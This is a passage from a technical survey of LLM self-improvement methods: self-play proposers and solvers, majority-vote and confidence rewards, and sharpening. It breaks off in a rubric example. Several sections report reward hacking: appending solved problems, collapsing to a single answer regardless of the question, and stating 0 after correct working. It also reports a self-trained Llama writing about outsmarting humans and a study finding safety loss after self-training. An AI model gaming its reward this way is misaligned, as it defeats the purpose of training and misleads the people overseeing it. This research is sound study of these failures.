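SEAL writes its own training text, but people still supply the questions used to judge that text. Self-play doesn't need questions from people. A proposer sets problems and a solver tries to solve them, and both roles use the same base model. In their survey, Chen and colleagues call the purest form "zero-data" self-play, because it starts with only a base model.

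When a model writes its own problems, it has no answer key, and the problems may not be worth solving. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) uses a Python interpreter to compute the answers, while *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) takes a vote among the solver's own answers. Both reward the proposer for problems of suitable difficulty.

### Absolute Zero and the Python interpreter

Every problem in Absolute Zero has three parts: a short program, an input, and the output that the program produces from it. The solver sees some of these and must supply the rest. Take this program:

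```python
def f(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[-2]
```

Given the input `[4, 9, 7]`, it returns 7. That yields three types of task:

- **Deduction:** The solver gets the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** The solver gets the program and the output, and looks for an input that produces it. The answer `[7, 8]` is as good as the original, because the checker runs the program on it and compares the outputs.
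- **Induction:** The solver gets several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, such as "returns the second-largest number", and writes the program. The checker also uses pairs that the solver has not seen, so a program that just lists the known answers fails.

Absolute Zero uses one model to both propose and solve problems. As the proposer, the model receives a few of its earlier problems and an instruction to write something different. For deduction and abduction, it writes a program and an input, and Python computes the output. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description. Python rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs when run twice. The proposer can therefore write a pointless problem, but the answer key will still be correct. However, nothing checks the descriptions in induction problems.

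The proposer's reward depends on $\bar{r}$, the solver's average success rate over several attempts:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proposer gets no reward for a problem that the solver always or never solves, and otherwise gets more for harder problems. The solver gets 1 for a correct answer and −0.5 for a wrong one, and either role gets −1 for badly formatted output. Both rewards update the same weights. The algorithm resembles GRPO, but it compares each reward with the average for that role and task type rather than with other attempts at the same prompt.

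Zhao and colleagues supplied only one problem, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they note that the model could have started without it. The table shows average accuracy before and after training, in per cent. The overall score is the mean of the other two.

| Base model | Coding | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
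| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

Every model improved more at maths than at coding, although all the training problems were about programs. The 7-billion-parameter Coder model scored 1.8 points higher overall than the best comparable model trained on human-made problems, which used 57,000 of them. Llama did slightly better with human-made problems, scoring 20.5% overall.

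These gains are partly due to starting from a base model, which has been trained on a great deal of human-written code and mathematics but answers questions poorly until further training teaches it how. The standard instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scores 46.7% overall, almost exactly what Absolute Zero reached from the same base model. Self-play may therefore have brought out abilities the model already had, as well as adding new ones.

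Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed. This table uses Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 39.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 43.3 |
| Deduction and abduction only | 43.8 |
| Proposer does not see earlier problems | 43.8 |
| Training for the solver role only | 45.4 |
| Full method | 46.8 |

The comparison between the last two rows is the most informative for recursive self-improvement, because a system that learns to set better problems is improving its own training. Training the proposer added only 1.4 of the 7 points. The other 5.6 came from practice on problems the model could already write when prompted.

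### R-Zero and the majority vote

A Python interpreter cannot settle a maths problem written in ordinary language. In R-Zero, the solver's most common answer becomes the label, meaning the answer that training treats as correct. The proposer, which Huang and colleagues call the Challenger, and the solver start as copies of one base model but then train separately. One round goes as follows:

1. The proposer writes problems, and the solver answers each one ten times.
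2. GRPO trains the proposer for five updates, with a higher reward the closer the solver's answers come to an even split.
3. The improved proposer writes 8,000 new problems. Training keeps those on which between three and seven of the solver's ten answers match the label.
4. GRPO trains the solver on these problems for 15 updates, with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise.

If $p$ is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer's reward is

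$$r_{\text{uncertainty}} = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

The two formulas favour different problems:

| Solve rate (Absolute Zero) or agreement (R-Zero) | Absolute Zero reward | R-Zero reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero gives the highest reward to problems that the solver rarely gets right, while R-Zero gives it to problems on which the solver's answers split evenly. Huang and colleagues justify R-Zero's choice with a theoretical result that the solver's potential to learn from a problem has a lower bound proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the solver's chance of success. The value of $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.09 at $p = 0.1$ or $0.9$. However, R-Zero measures only how often the solver's answers agree, not how often they are correct.

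Suppose the correct answer is 20, and the solver answers 18 five times, 20 three times and something else twice. The proposer gets the full reward of 1, and the label is 18. If the solver later makes five attempts and answers 18 three times and 20 twice, GRPO gives each wrong attempt an advantage of +0.82 and each correct one −1.22. An ambiguous problem can split the solver's answers as a difficult one can, so the proposer can also get rewards for bad wording. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero to train models that use tools on images, makes the related criticism that the reward measures how uncertain the solver is, but not whether a problem would make it better at using tools.

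R-Zero also penalises repetition by subtracting from each problem's reward the share of the batch made up of that problem and its near-copies. If 32 of 128 problems are nearly alike, each loses 0.25. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 49.1% on maths after training with this penalty and 45.8% after training without it.

The next table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on seven maths benchmarks. In the middle column, the solver trained on problems from an untrained proposer.

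| Base model | Before | Untrained proposer | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

Training the proposer accounts for two thirds of the gain in the 4-billion-parameter model but only a third in Qwen3-8B. Scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning also rose, but the size of the rise is uncertain because the paper gives the untrained 4-billion-parameter model's score on one of those tests, MMLU-Pro, as 50.6% in one table and 37.4% in another.

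R-Zero may be more useful as preparation for training on human-labelled problems than as a replacement for it. Huang and colleagues trained the models on human-labelled maths problems with and without R-Zero first. Using R-Zero first raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score by up to 2.35 points and the 8-billion-parameter model's by up to 3.69.

### Harder problems, worse labels

The 4-billion-parameter model's gains ran out quickly in the round-by-round results. GPT-4o and Gemini each estimated what share of R-Zero's labels was correct.

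| Round | Maths accuracy (%) | Change (points) | Correct labels, GPT-4o (%) | Correct labels, Gemini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.6 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | +5.5 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| 2 | 48.4 | +0.4 | 69.0 | 56.2 |
| 3 | 49.1 | +0.6 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| 4 | 46.5 | −2.6 | – | 42.2 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, and the fourth round undid about 40% of it. The 8-billion-parameter model also improved most in the first of its three rounds, gaining 4.2 points, then 1.3 in the next two combined. These figures are from the *R-Zero* project page, whose scores differ slightly from those in the later paper.

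The proposer's problems got harder, as its reward encouraged. The solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's problems correctly but only 47% of the third round's. Voting is less reliable on harder problems, so the labels got worse. Both outside models' estimates of label accuracy fall steeply, though they are 8 to 14 points apart, which suggests that these models' own answers were often wrong too. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar decline in a system that works with images, VisPlay, whose labels fell from 72% to 61% correct over three rounds.

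Huang and colleagues doubt that bad labels fully explain the drop in performance, and suggest model collapse as another cause. Their model with 4 billion weights coped with worse labels than the smaller ones. In the round when performance first fell, 42.2% of its labels were correct, compared with 52.2% for the 1.7-billion model and 53.4% for the 0.6-billion one. Comparing each model's best round overstates the difference, because those labels came before the drop. In those rounds, 48.8% of labels were correct for the 4-billion model and 70.6% for the 0.6-billion one, which peaked after the first round.

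Giving both roles to one set of weights made R-Zero less stable. Maths accuracy peaked at 47.3% after the first round and fell to 43.9% by the fourth, while the share of correct labels fell to about a third by the third round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote. Absolute Zero also uses one set of weights, but the interpreter supplies the answers, so the model's overconfidence cannot corrupt them.

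### Why correct answers are not enough

Self-play can stall even with a reliable answer key. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that many self-play systems plateau because they produce more data but no more learnable information. For example, a model that has mastered two-digit addition would learn nothing from another 10,000 correctly solved problems of that kind. Random strings wouldn't help either, because they are unpredictable but contain no pattern to learn.

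In experiments on a self-play coding task, they found that improvement lasted only if learnable information increased from one round to the next. Their position paper separates the roles of proposer, solver and verifier, which provides the training signal. Any of the three can become the bottleneck. A better solver gains little from a proposer that keeps setting the same problems, and a more inventive proposer doesn't help if the verifier cannot judge its problems.

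The choice of training tasks can matter as much as the reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied a "data gate" that controls which self-made tasks the model trains on. Training improved the model with the gate on, but with the gate off and the same rewards, performance collapsed to below its starting level. R-Zero uses a simple gate of this kind, keeping only problems with three to seven matching answers. Removing it lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's average general reasoning score from 31.2% to 26.7%.

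Proposed tasks also tend to cover a narrow range. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) explain that a proposer without outside correction favours tidy, familiar tasks like those in its training data and neglects rare but demanding ones. They asked several models to write 1,000 questions each and measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of question a set contains. Without any examples, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1. A set of 175 human-written instructions scored 20.0, and using all of them to guide generation raised the score to 29.1. The models did not go through self-play for this test, so the low scores show that proposers start out narrow, before any further narrowing during training.

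Difficulty rewards can also make training unstable. The proposer's reward depends on the current solver, so a problem that earned a high reward in one round may earn nothing in the next. In *DARC*, Fan, Ye and Lin (2026) identify this changing reward and errors in self-made labels as two causes of instability. Their method trains the proposer in a separate first stage to write problems of a chosen difficulty.

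### Why Go was easier

Self-play has worked far better in board games. AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, and systems of this type surpassed the best human players. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) point out that the rules of a board game determine exactly which moves are legal and how each game ends. The result of a game is therefore equally reliable whether beginners or champions play it, whereas R-Zero's labels become less reliable as its problems get harder.

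Self-play in Go also keeps the difficulty right, because a player's opponent is a copy of itself that improves at the same rate, so the games stay close. Winning those games is also the skill that training is meant to teach. But a model that proposes maths problems can make a problem harder without making it more useful, for example by adding tedious arithmetic.

Molfetta and colleagues used this advantage of games to train a language model. They trained separate game-playing networks through self-play, then turned the networks' analysis of each position into text that compares the chosen move with its alternatives. A program replayed the moves to check them. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on this text raised its average on six maths benchmarks from 24.1% to 36.6%, and its win rate in games it had not trained on from 15% to 45%. The language model took no part in the self-play, so its mistakes could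 not affect the training data and its progress did not improve the next set of data.

### Bringing in outside information

Most remedies for stalled self-play give the system something it could not produce by itself. Liu and colleagues make three proposals, according to Paper Notes' summary of their paper: "asymmetric co-evolution", in which progress in one role strengthens another; growth in the model's capacity; and an active search for new information.

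*Dr. Zero* (2026) does the last of these with a search engine. Its proposer looks up facts and turns them into questions, and its solver learns to find the answers by searching. The system uses no human-written training questions, but it draws its questions from outside documents, so it doesn't depend only on what the model already knows. *Agent0* also trains two agents from one base model and gives them tools, which lets them attempt problems the model could not handle alone.

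*π-Play* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines the search-engine approach with self-distillation. Suppose the proposer looks up a novelist, then the town where she was born, then the river that runs through it. It can then ask which river flows through the birthplace of the author of a certain book. Other self-play methods discard the record of these searches, which shows how to get from the book to the river. π-Play gives this record to a teacher as privileged context, as OPSD does with worked solutions.

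The student learns from the teacher's feedback and from a GRPO reward for the correct answer, and the teacher follows the student gradually, as in SDFT. If the student solves a question in $k$ of $n$ attempts, the proposer earns a difficulty reward of $(n-k)/(n-1)$, or zero when $k$ is 0 or $n$, plus a bonus for format. With five attempts, one success earns 1 and three earn 0.5. The difficulty reward is Absolute Zero's, rescaled so that its maximum is 1.

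The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on seven question-answering benchmarks. In the first column, the model had the search engine but no further training. The second column shows Search-R1, which learns from human-made questions and answers.

| Model | No training | Search-R1 | Best other self-play method | π-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9.8 | 34.2 | 35.2 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 23.8 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 39.6 |
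| Qwen3-8B | 21.3 | 34.7 | 39.3 | 40.0 |

All the trained models did far better than the untrained ones, and self-play matched or beat training on human-made questions. π-Play beat other self-play methods by only 0.5 to 1.6 points. Its clearer advantage is speed, since Zhang and colleagues report that it improved two to three times as efficiently as conventional self-play.

For programming, researchers have used existing code as the outside source. Self-play SWE-RL, a 2025 method from Meta, has one model plant bugs in real software projects and learn to repair them, with tests to check the repairs. But planted bugs may differ from those programmers make. Stash's *Self-play, but only with an Anchor*, a digest of conference papers, describes an experiment in which this kind of self-play made a model worse at fixing human-written bugs. Steering the planted bugs towards 900 reference bugs reversed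 the decline, with a score of 36.1% against 29.1%. Another method in the digest, GASP, gives an Absolute Zero-style proposer 146 hard problems from the practice site LeetCode to work towards.

Program-Verified Self-Evolution replaces the vote with computed answers for questions about images. A model describes an image as a structured list of claims, and a visual checker verifies them one at a time. Programs then write questions from the description and compute the answers. This removes reasoning errors from the answer key, but a false claim the checker misses still produces a wrong answer.

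### Safety behaviour after self-training

Zhao and colleagues noticed worrying passages in the reasoning of the Llama model they trained with Absolute Zero. In one, the model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that self-play still needs human oversight, even when people no longer choose the problems. These passages do not show that training made the model more dangerous, because the researchers did not measure how often the original Llama model wrote such things or whether the trained model acted on them.

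*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested safety behaviour more directly by comparing models before and after self-training, including models trained with Absolute Zero, and reported that the models became less safe. Catastrophic forgetting is one possible explanation. Absolute Zero rewards a model for writing and solving problems about programs, and that reward does nothing to preserve the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

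## Majority vote and confidence as rewards

R-Zero uses a majority vote among the solver's answers to decide which one counts as correct, but the model also writes the problems, so a bad result can come from the vote or the problems. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of vote to existing questions, with the answers withheld. It is called Test-Time Reinforcement Learning because the model trains on the same questions that it then has to answer. Intuitor instead rewards the model for being confident. Neither TTRL nor Intuitor needs an answer key, a verifier or a judge.

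### Rewarding the most common answer

For each question, TTRL samples 64 answers and treats the most common one as correct. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of them. If $a_1, \dots, a_N$ are the sampled answers, the label and the rewards are

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a], \qquad r_i = \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

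Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on three maths benchmarks and on the science test GPQA. The table shows average accuracy before and after training, in per cent.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
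| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The maths gains were large, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 7-billion-parameter maths model's gain there is about eight more problems solved. Gains on GPQA were much smaller. TTRL also raised the AIME score of DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already gone through extensive reasoning training, from 51.7% to 69.2%.

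A model trained with TTRL can become more accurate than its original majority vote, even though voting is the only source of labels. On AMC, single answers from the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model beat the original model's vote among 16 answers by more than 20 points. TTRL takes a new vote at every step, so the labels improve as the model does.

Another reason the method works on hard questions, according to Zuo and colleagues, is that a reward can be correct even when the majority vote is wrong. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter maths model's vote initially picked the right answer for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer is 20, and ten samples contain three 18s, one 20 and six other answers, all different. The label, 18, is wrong, but the six scattered answers correctly get a reward of 0. The 92% is still less reassuring than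 it looks, because whenever the label is wrong, every answer that gets a reward of 1 is wrong too.

Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. The model may have learned, in part, to stop and state its answer. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 25.9% on the easiest MATH-500 problems, but 36.3% on those of medium difficulty. Its answers to the easy problems averaged 2,339 tokens, not far below the limit of 3,072. Training on the easy problems raised its score on them to 71.2% and cut the average length to 624 tokens.

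### Rewarding confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which replaces the reward in GRPO with "self-certainty". For an answer $o$ to a question $q$, this is the average KL divergence from a uniform distribution $U$ over the vocabulary to the model's next-token distribution $p$:

$$u(o \mid q) = \frac{1}{|o|} \sum_{i=1}^{|o|} D_{KL}\big(U \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid q, o_{<i})\big)$$

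With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a self-certainty of 0. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.02, and 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.51. The formula does not refer to the correct answer, or even to the model's final answer.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems. The table shows accuracy in per cent on two maths benchmarks and two programming benchmarks.

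| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| GRPO with correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| GRPO with majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Intuitor | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Intuitor did slightly worse than GRPO at maths but better at programming, which its training did not cover. Zhao and colleagues attribute the programming result to longer reasoning, since the trained model often explained its approach before writing code. As with TTRL, part of the gain can come from learning how to respond. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 wrote repetitive nonsense when prompted in a chat format and scored 0.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Training with Intuitor raised its score to 71.1%.

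The model can also exploit a confidence reward. When a frozen copy of the original model computed self-certainty, the model in training learned after about 100 updates to append an already solved problem to its answer, which raised its reward while accuracy collapsed. Computing self-certainty with the current model prevented this in the researchers' experiments.

### Two questions and sharpening

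A simple example shows how a vote can raise accuracy while making some questions unsolvable. Suppose a model's answers to two questions have these probabilities:

- **Question A:** The right answer has 45%, and two wrong answers have 30% and 25%.
- **Question B:** The right answer has 30%, and two wrong answers have 50% and 20%.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves, in a simplified setting, that training with a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the most common answer to 1, even if that answer is wrong.

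| | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question A | 45 | 100 |
| Question B | 30 | 0 |
| Average pass@1 | 37.5 | 50 |
| Average pass@10 | 98.5 | 50 |

Average accuracy rises by 12.5 points, but the model can no longer solve question B in any number of attempts.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this kind of change "sharpening". A sharpened model $\hat{\pi}$ gives the response that the base model itself rates highest:

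$$\hat{\pi}(x) \approx \arg\max_y \, r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x; \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The self-reward $r_{\text{self}}$ can be any measure of certainty computed from the base model alone. Huang and colleagues mostly study the log-probability of the whole response. With that reward and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}^{1+1/\beta}$. If $\beta = 1$, this squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. If we treat each answer as a whole response, the probability of the right answer rises from 45% to 57% for question A and falls from 30% to 24% for question B. A weaker penalty moves both probabilities closer to the limit in the table.

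Sharpening cannot give a model new information, but it can make the information the model already has easier to use. A model can quickly compute how probable a given response is, but finding its most probable response can require an infeasible search. Training does some of that search in advance. Sharpening helps only if the model's more probable responses are usually better and the model already gives good responses a reasonable probability.

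### The generation-verification gap

How much a model can gain from judging its own answers depends on how well it judges them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap. Let $J(f)$ be the average score of a model $f$, and let $f[w(\hat{u}_g)]$ be the distribution of its answers after a verifier $g$ has reweighted them, for example by discarding those it rates poorly. The gap is

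$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f).$$

In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model, so this "verifier" is a judge. In the two-question example, filtering by majority vote gives a gap of +55 points on question A and −30 on question B, averaging +12.5.

Song and colleagues asked models to grade their own answers and found that how much filtering by those grades improved accuracy depended on the task. On trivia questions, Qwen2-72B answered 41.5% correctly, and filtering changed its accuracy by less than 0.3 points. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, which are easier to check than to solve, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%. Qwen2 models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained essentially nothing on sudoku, so a task that is easy to check in principle may still be too hard for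 some models to check.

The gap also closes over repeated rounds. On GSM8K, it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and it did not last noticeably longer in the larger ones. Yu and colleagues show a similar plateau in two newer Qwen maths models trained on self-generated labels. The larger one improved from 45.3% to 50.6% in three rounds, after which further training helped little or made it worse.

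### Why wrong votes can still help

The two-question example treats each question separately, but in practice one update combines many questions. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that less than 1% of the change in a model's output on a question comes from that question's own contribution to the update, and the rest comes from the other questions. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of the 76 questions where the vote was wrong.

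This works if the wrong votes push the model in unrelated directions, so that their effects largely cancel while the correct votes add up. Wilson and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing the update from each reward with the update from true labels. In the table, an agreement of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction on average, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means they conflict. All figures come from the same answers by Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

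| Reward | Wrong rewards (%) | Agreement with true labels |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards, some reversed at random | 20.4 | 1.01 |
| True rewards, some reversed by answer length | 20.4 | 0.29 |
| Majority vote | 7.5 | 1.00 |
| Answer with the most total self-certainty | 23.3 | 0.98 |
| Intuitor | – | 0.90 |

The slight excess over 1 is sampling error. The first two rows have the same error rate, but errors that follow a common rule do far more damage.

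Confidence rewards favour confident answers to every question, including confident mistakes, so their errors reinforce one another instead of cancelling. The effect was modest in Qwen models once the researchers controlled for answer length, with an agreement of 0.94 to 0.97. In two instruction-tuned Llama models, agreement fell to between 0.76 and 0.79. These figures come from single updates, so they do not show how much accuracy a full training run would lose.

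Training on majority votes also corrected some wrong majority answers on new problems. Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of 134 hard MATH-500 problems. After 20 updates on other problems, it was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would explain. Across all of MATH-500, the accuracy of a majority vote among 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on votes, compared with 84.5% after training on true labels.

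Larger samples correct only some wrong majority votes. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates cases where the model's most probable answer is wrong from those where it is right but the sample happens to favour another answer. For example, if the right answer has a probability of 45% and a wrong one has 40%, a vote among 64 samples picks the wrong one about a third of the time. More samples would make that error less likely, but when the most probable answer is wrong, they would make the vote more likely to pick it.

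### Collapse into a single answer

A model can also earn a perfect majority-vote reward by giving the same answer to every question. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, observed this in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained it with majority-vote rewards on DAPO, a set of about 17,400 maths problems, and tested it on three separate contests. Accuracy first rose about as fast as with true labels and roughly doubled. It peaked after 400 to 600 updates, then collapsed as the reward jumped. The model had started writing nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

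*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives examples of this reward hacking. After 846 updates on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a question about a spinning wheel. All its attempts agreed, so each earned the full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) likewise reports that three Qwen models declined sharply with majority-vote training.

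TTRL may have avoided this because its benchmarks are small. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model soon settled on one answer to each problem, so all its attempts earned the same reward and there was nothing more to learn. A large dataset keeps supplying new questions on which the attempts disagree, and the model can easily remove that disagreement by giving every question the same answer. Batch size might matter too. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 questions per update, but Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared signal dominates only beyond a few dozen. Their own vote-trained runs were too short to rule out a later collapse with larger batches.

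Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Stopping early:** Accuracy peaked at nearly the same point on every test, so a labelled sample of 1% of the training problems was enough to choose when to stop.
- **Easier problems:** Training on the third of the problems with the strongest majorities delayed the collapse and brought accuracy close to that of training with true labels on the full set.
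- **Frozen labels:** Taking all the votes in advance from the original model kept training stable and gave similar accuracy.

The result with frozen labels matters for recursive self-improvement because, if frozen labels work as well as fresh ones, the better labels that a better model produces contribute little to further improvement. Wilson and colleagues found the opposite in single updates, where labels from the original model were almost as accurate as fresh ones but produced a much smaller share of the improvement that true labels would. The two experiments used different models and measures, so the value of fresh labels remains uncertain.

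Another remedy is to check the votes with external tools, although this brings back the outside check that TTRL was meant to avoid. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and uses such tools to correct this.

### Random rewards and the Qwen models

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that random rewards, and even rewards for wrong answers, improved some Qwen models. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so any lasting gain from it must have another cause, such as the model learning to use a habit it already had. The same cause could partly explain gains from majority voting on these models.

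The effect does not appear in every experiment. Zhao and colleagues found that Intuitor improved the model, while random rewards made training collapse. But when a study uses only Qwen models, it is hard to separate the reward's effect from the model's peculiarities. Shafayat and colleagues trained only Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Wilson and colleagues, who acknowledge the problem, ran their full training only on Qwen3-4B-Base.

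TTRL has broader support because Zuo and colleagues also tested Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models, most of which improved, though by widely varying amounts. Averaged over the four benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 23.8 points and Llama-3.1-8B gained 8.2. Training each model with random rewards as well would show how much of its gain comes from the votes.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

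Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models new abilities or mostly makes them use existing ones more reliably, even when the rewards come from true labels. Yue and co-authors asked this question in 2025 about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. One way to test it is pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. If training only makes existing abilities more reliable, the trained model should lead when k is small and the base model should catch up or overtake it as k grows, whereas a model that gained new abilities should stay ahead.

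Several results are consistent with sharpening. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained a Qwen1.5 model on answers it had approved itself, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. Repeated unchecked self-distillation in *SPECTRUM* had the same effect. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 by 23.7 points, but raised the accuracy of a majority vote among 64 answers by only 2.6. Training with true labels improved majority-vote accuracy more, but did not clearly widen the range of problems the model could solve. After ten updates, pass@64 on the hard problems was 85.5% with true labels and 86.2% with votes.

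Other results suggest that training can add abilities. SDFT stayed ahead of the original model as k grew, and SDPO found solutions to hard problems more often than repeated sampling did. Both methods used outside information, which may explain how they could go beyond sharpening, so their results are weak evidence of what votes or confidence can do alone.

Pass@k cannot fully settle the dispute, partly because a large k rewards lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve a problem within 1,000 attempts about 63% of the time. A small k can miss rare successes. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, its pass@64 is about 0.6%, and most tests would record the problem as unsolved. Raising its success rate to 50% would then look like a new ability, although the original model could already solve the problem occasionally.

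## Rubrics as rewards for tasks that cannot be checked

Majority voting needs answers that can match exactly. Two good replies to a patient with chest pain will differ in almost every sentence, so no reply is the most common one, and no program can check which is better. Rewarding a model's own confidence works with any text, but models can exploit that reward. Researchers therefore usually use a language model to judge replies and assign the reward.

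*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) used the model being trained as its own judge. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, scored them, and was then trained to favor the ones it had scored highly. This design suits recursive self-improvement because a better model may also be a better judge. But no external check corrects the scores when the model mistakes a false claim for a true one.

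Most recent work uses separate models to answer and to judge, and gives the judge written criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of written criteria to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method that applied one fixed list of principles to every prompt. Newer methods use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, written for each prompt, and the judge marks the answers against it.

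### Writing and scoring a rubric

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write rubrics for medical questions and o3-mini write them for science questions. Each model received the question and a reference answer, and sorted its criteria into four categories: essential, important, optional and pitfall (a common mistake to avoid). The average rubric had 7.5 criteria.

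One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause complications. Suppose a model calculates 780 correctly and recommends giving all of it. A strict judge would mark the answer like this:

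| Criterion (shortened) | Category | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
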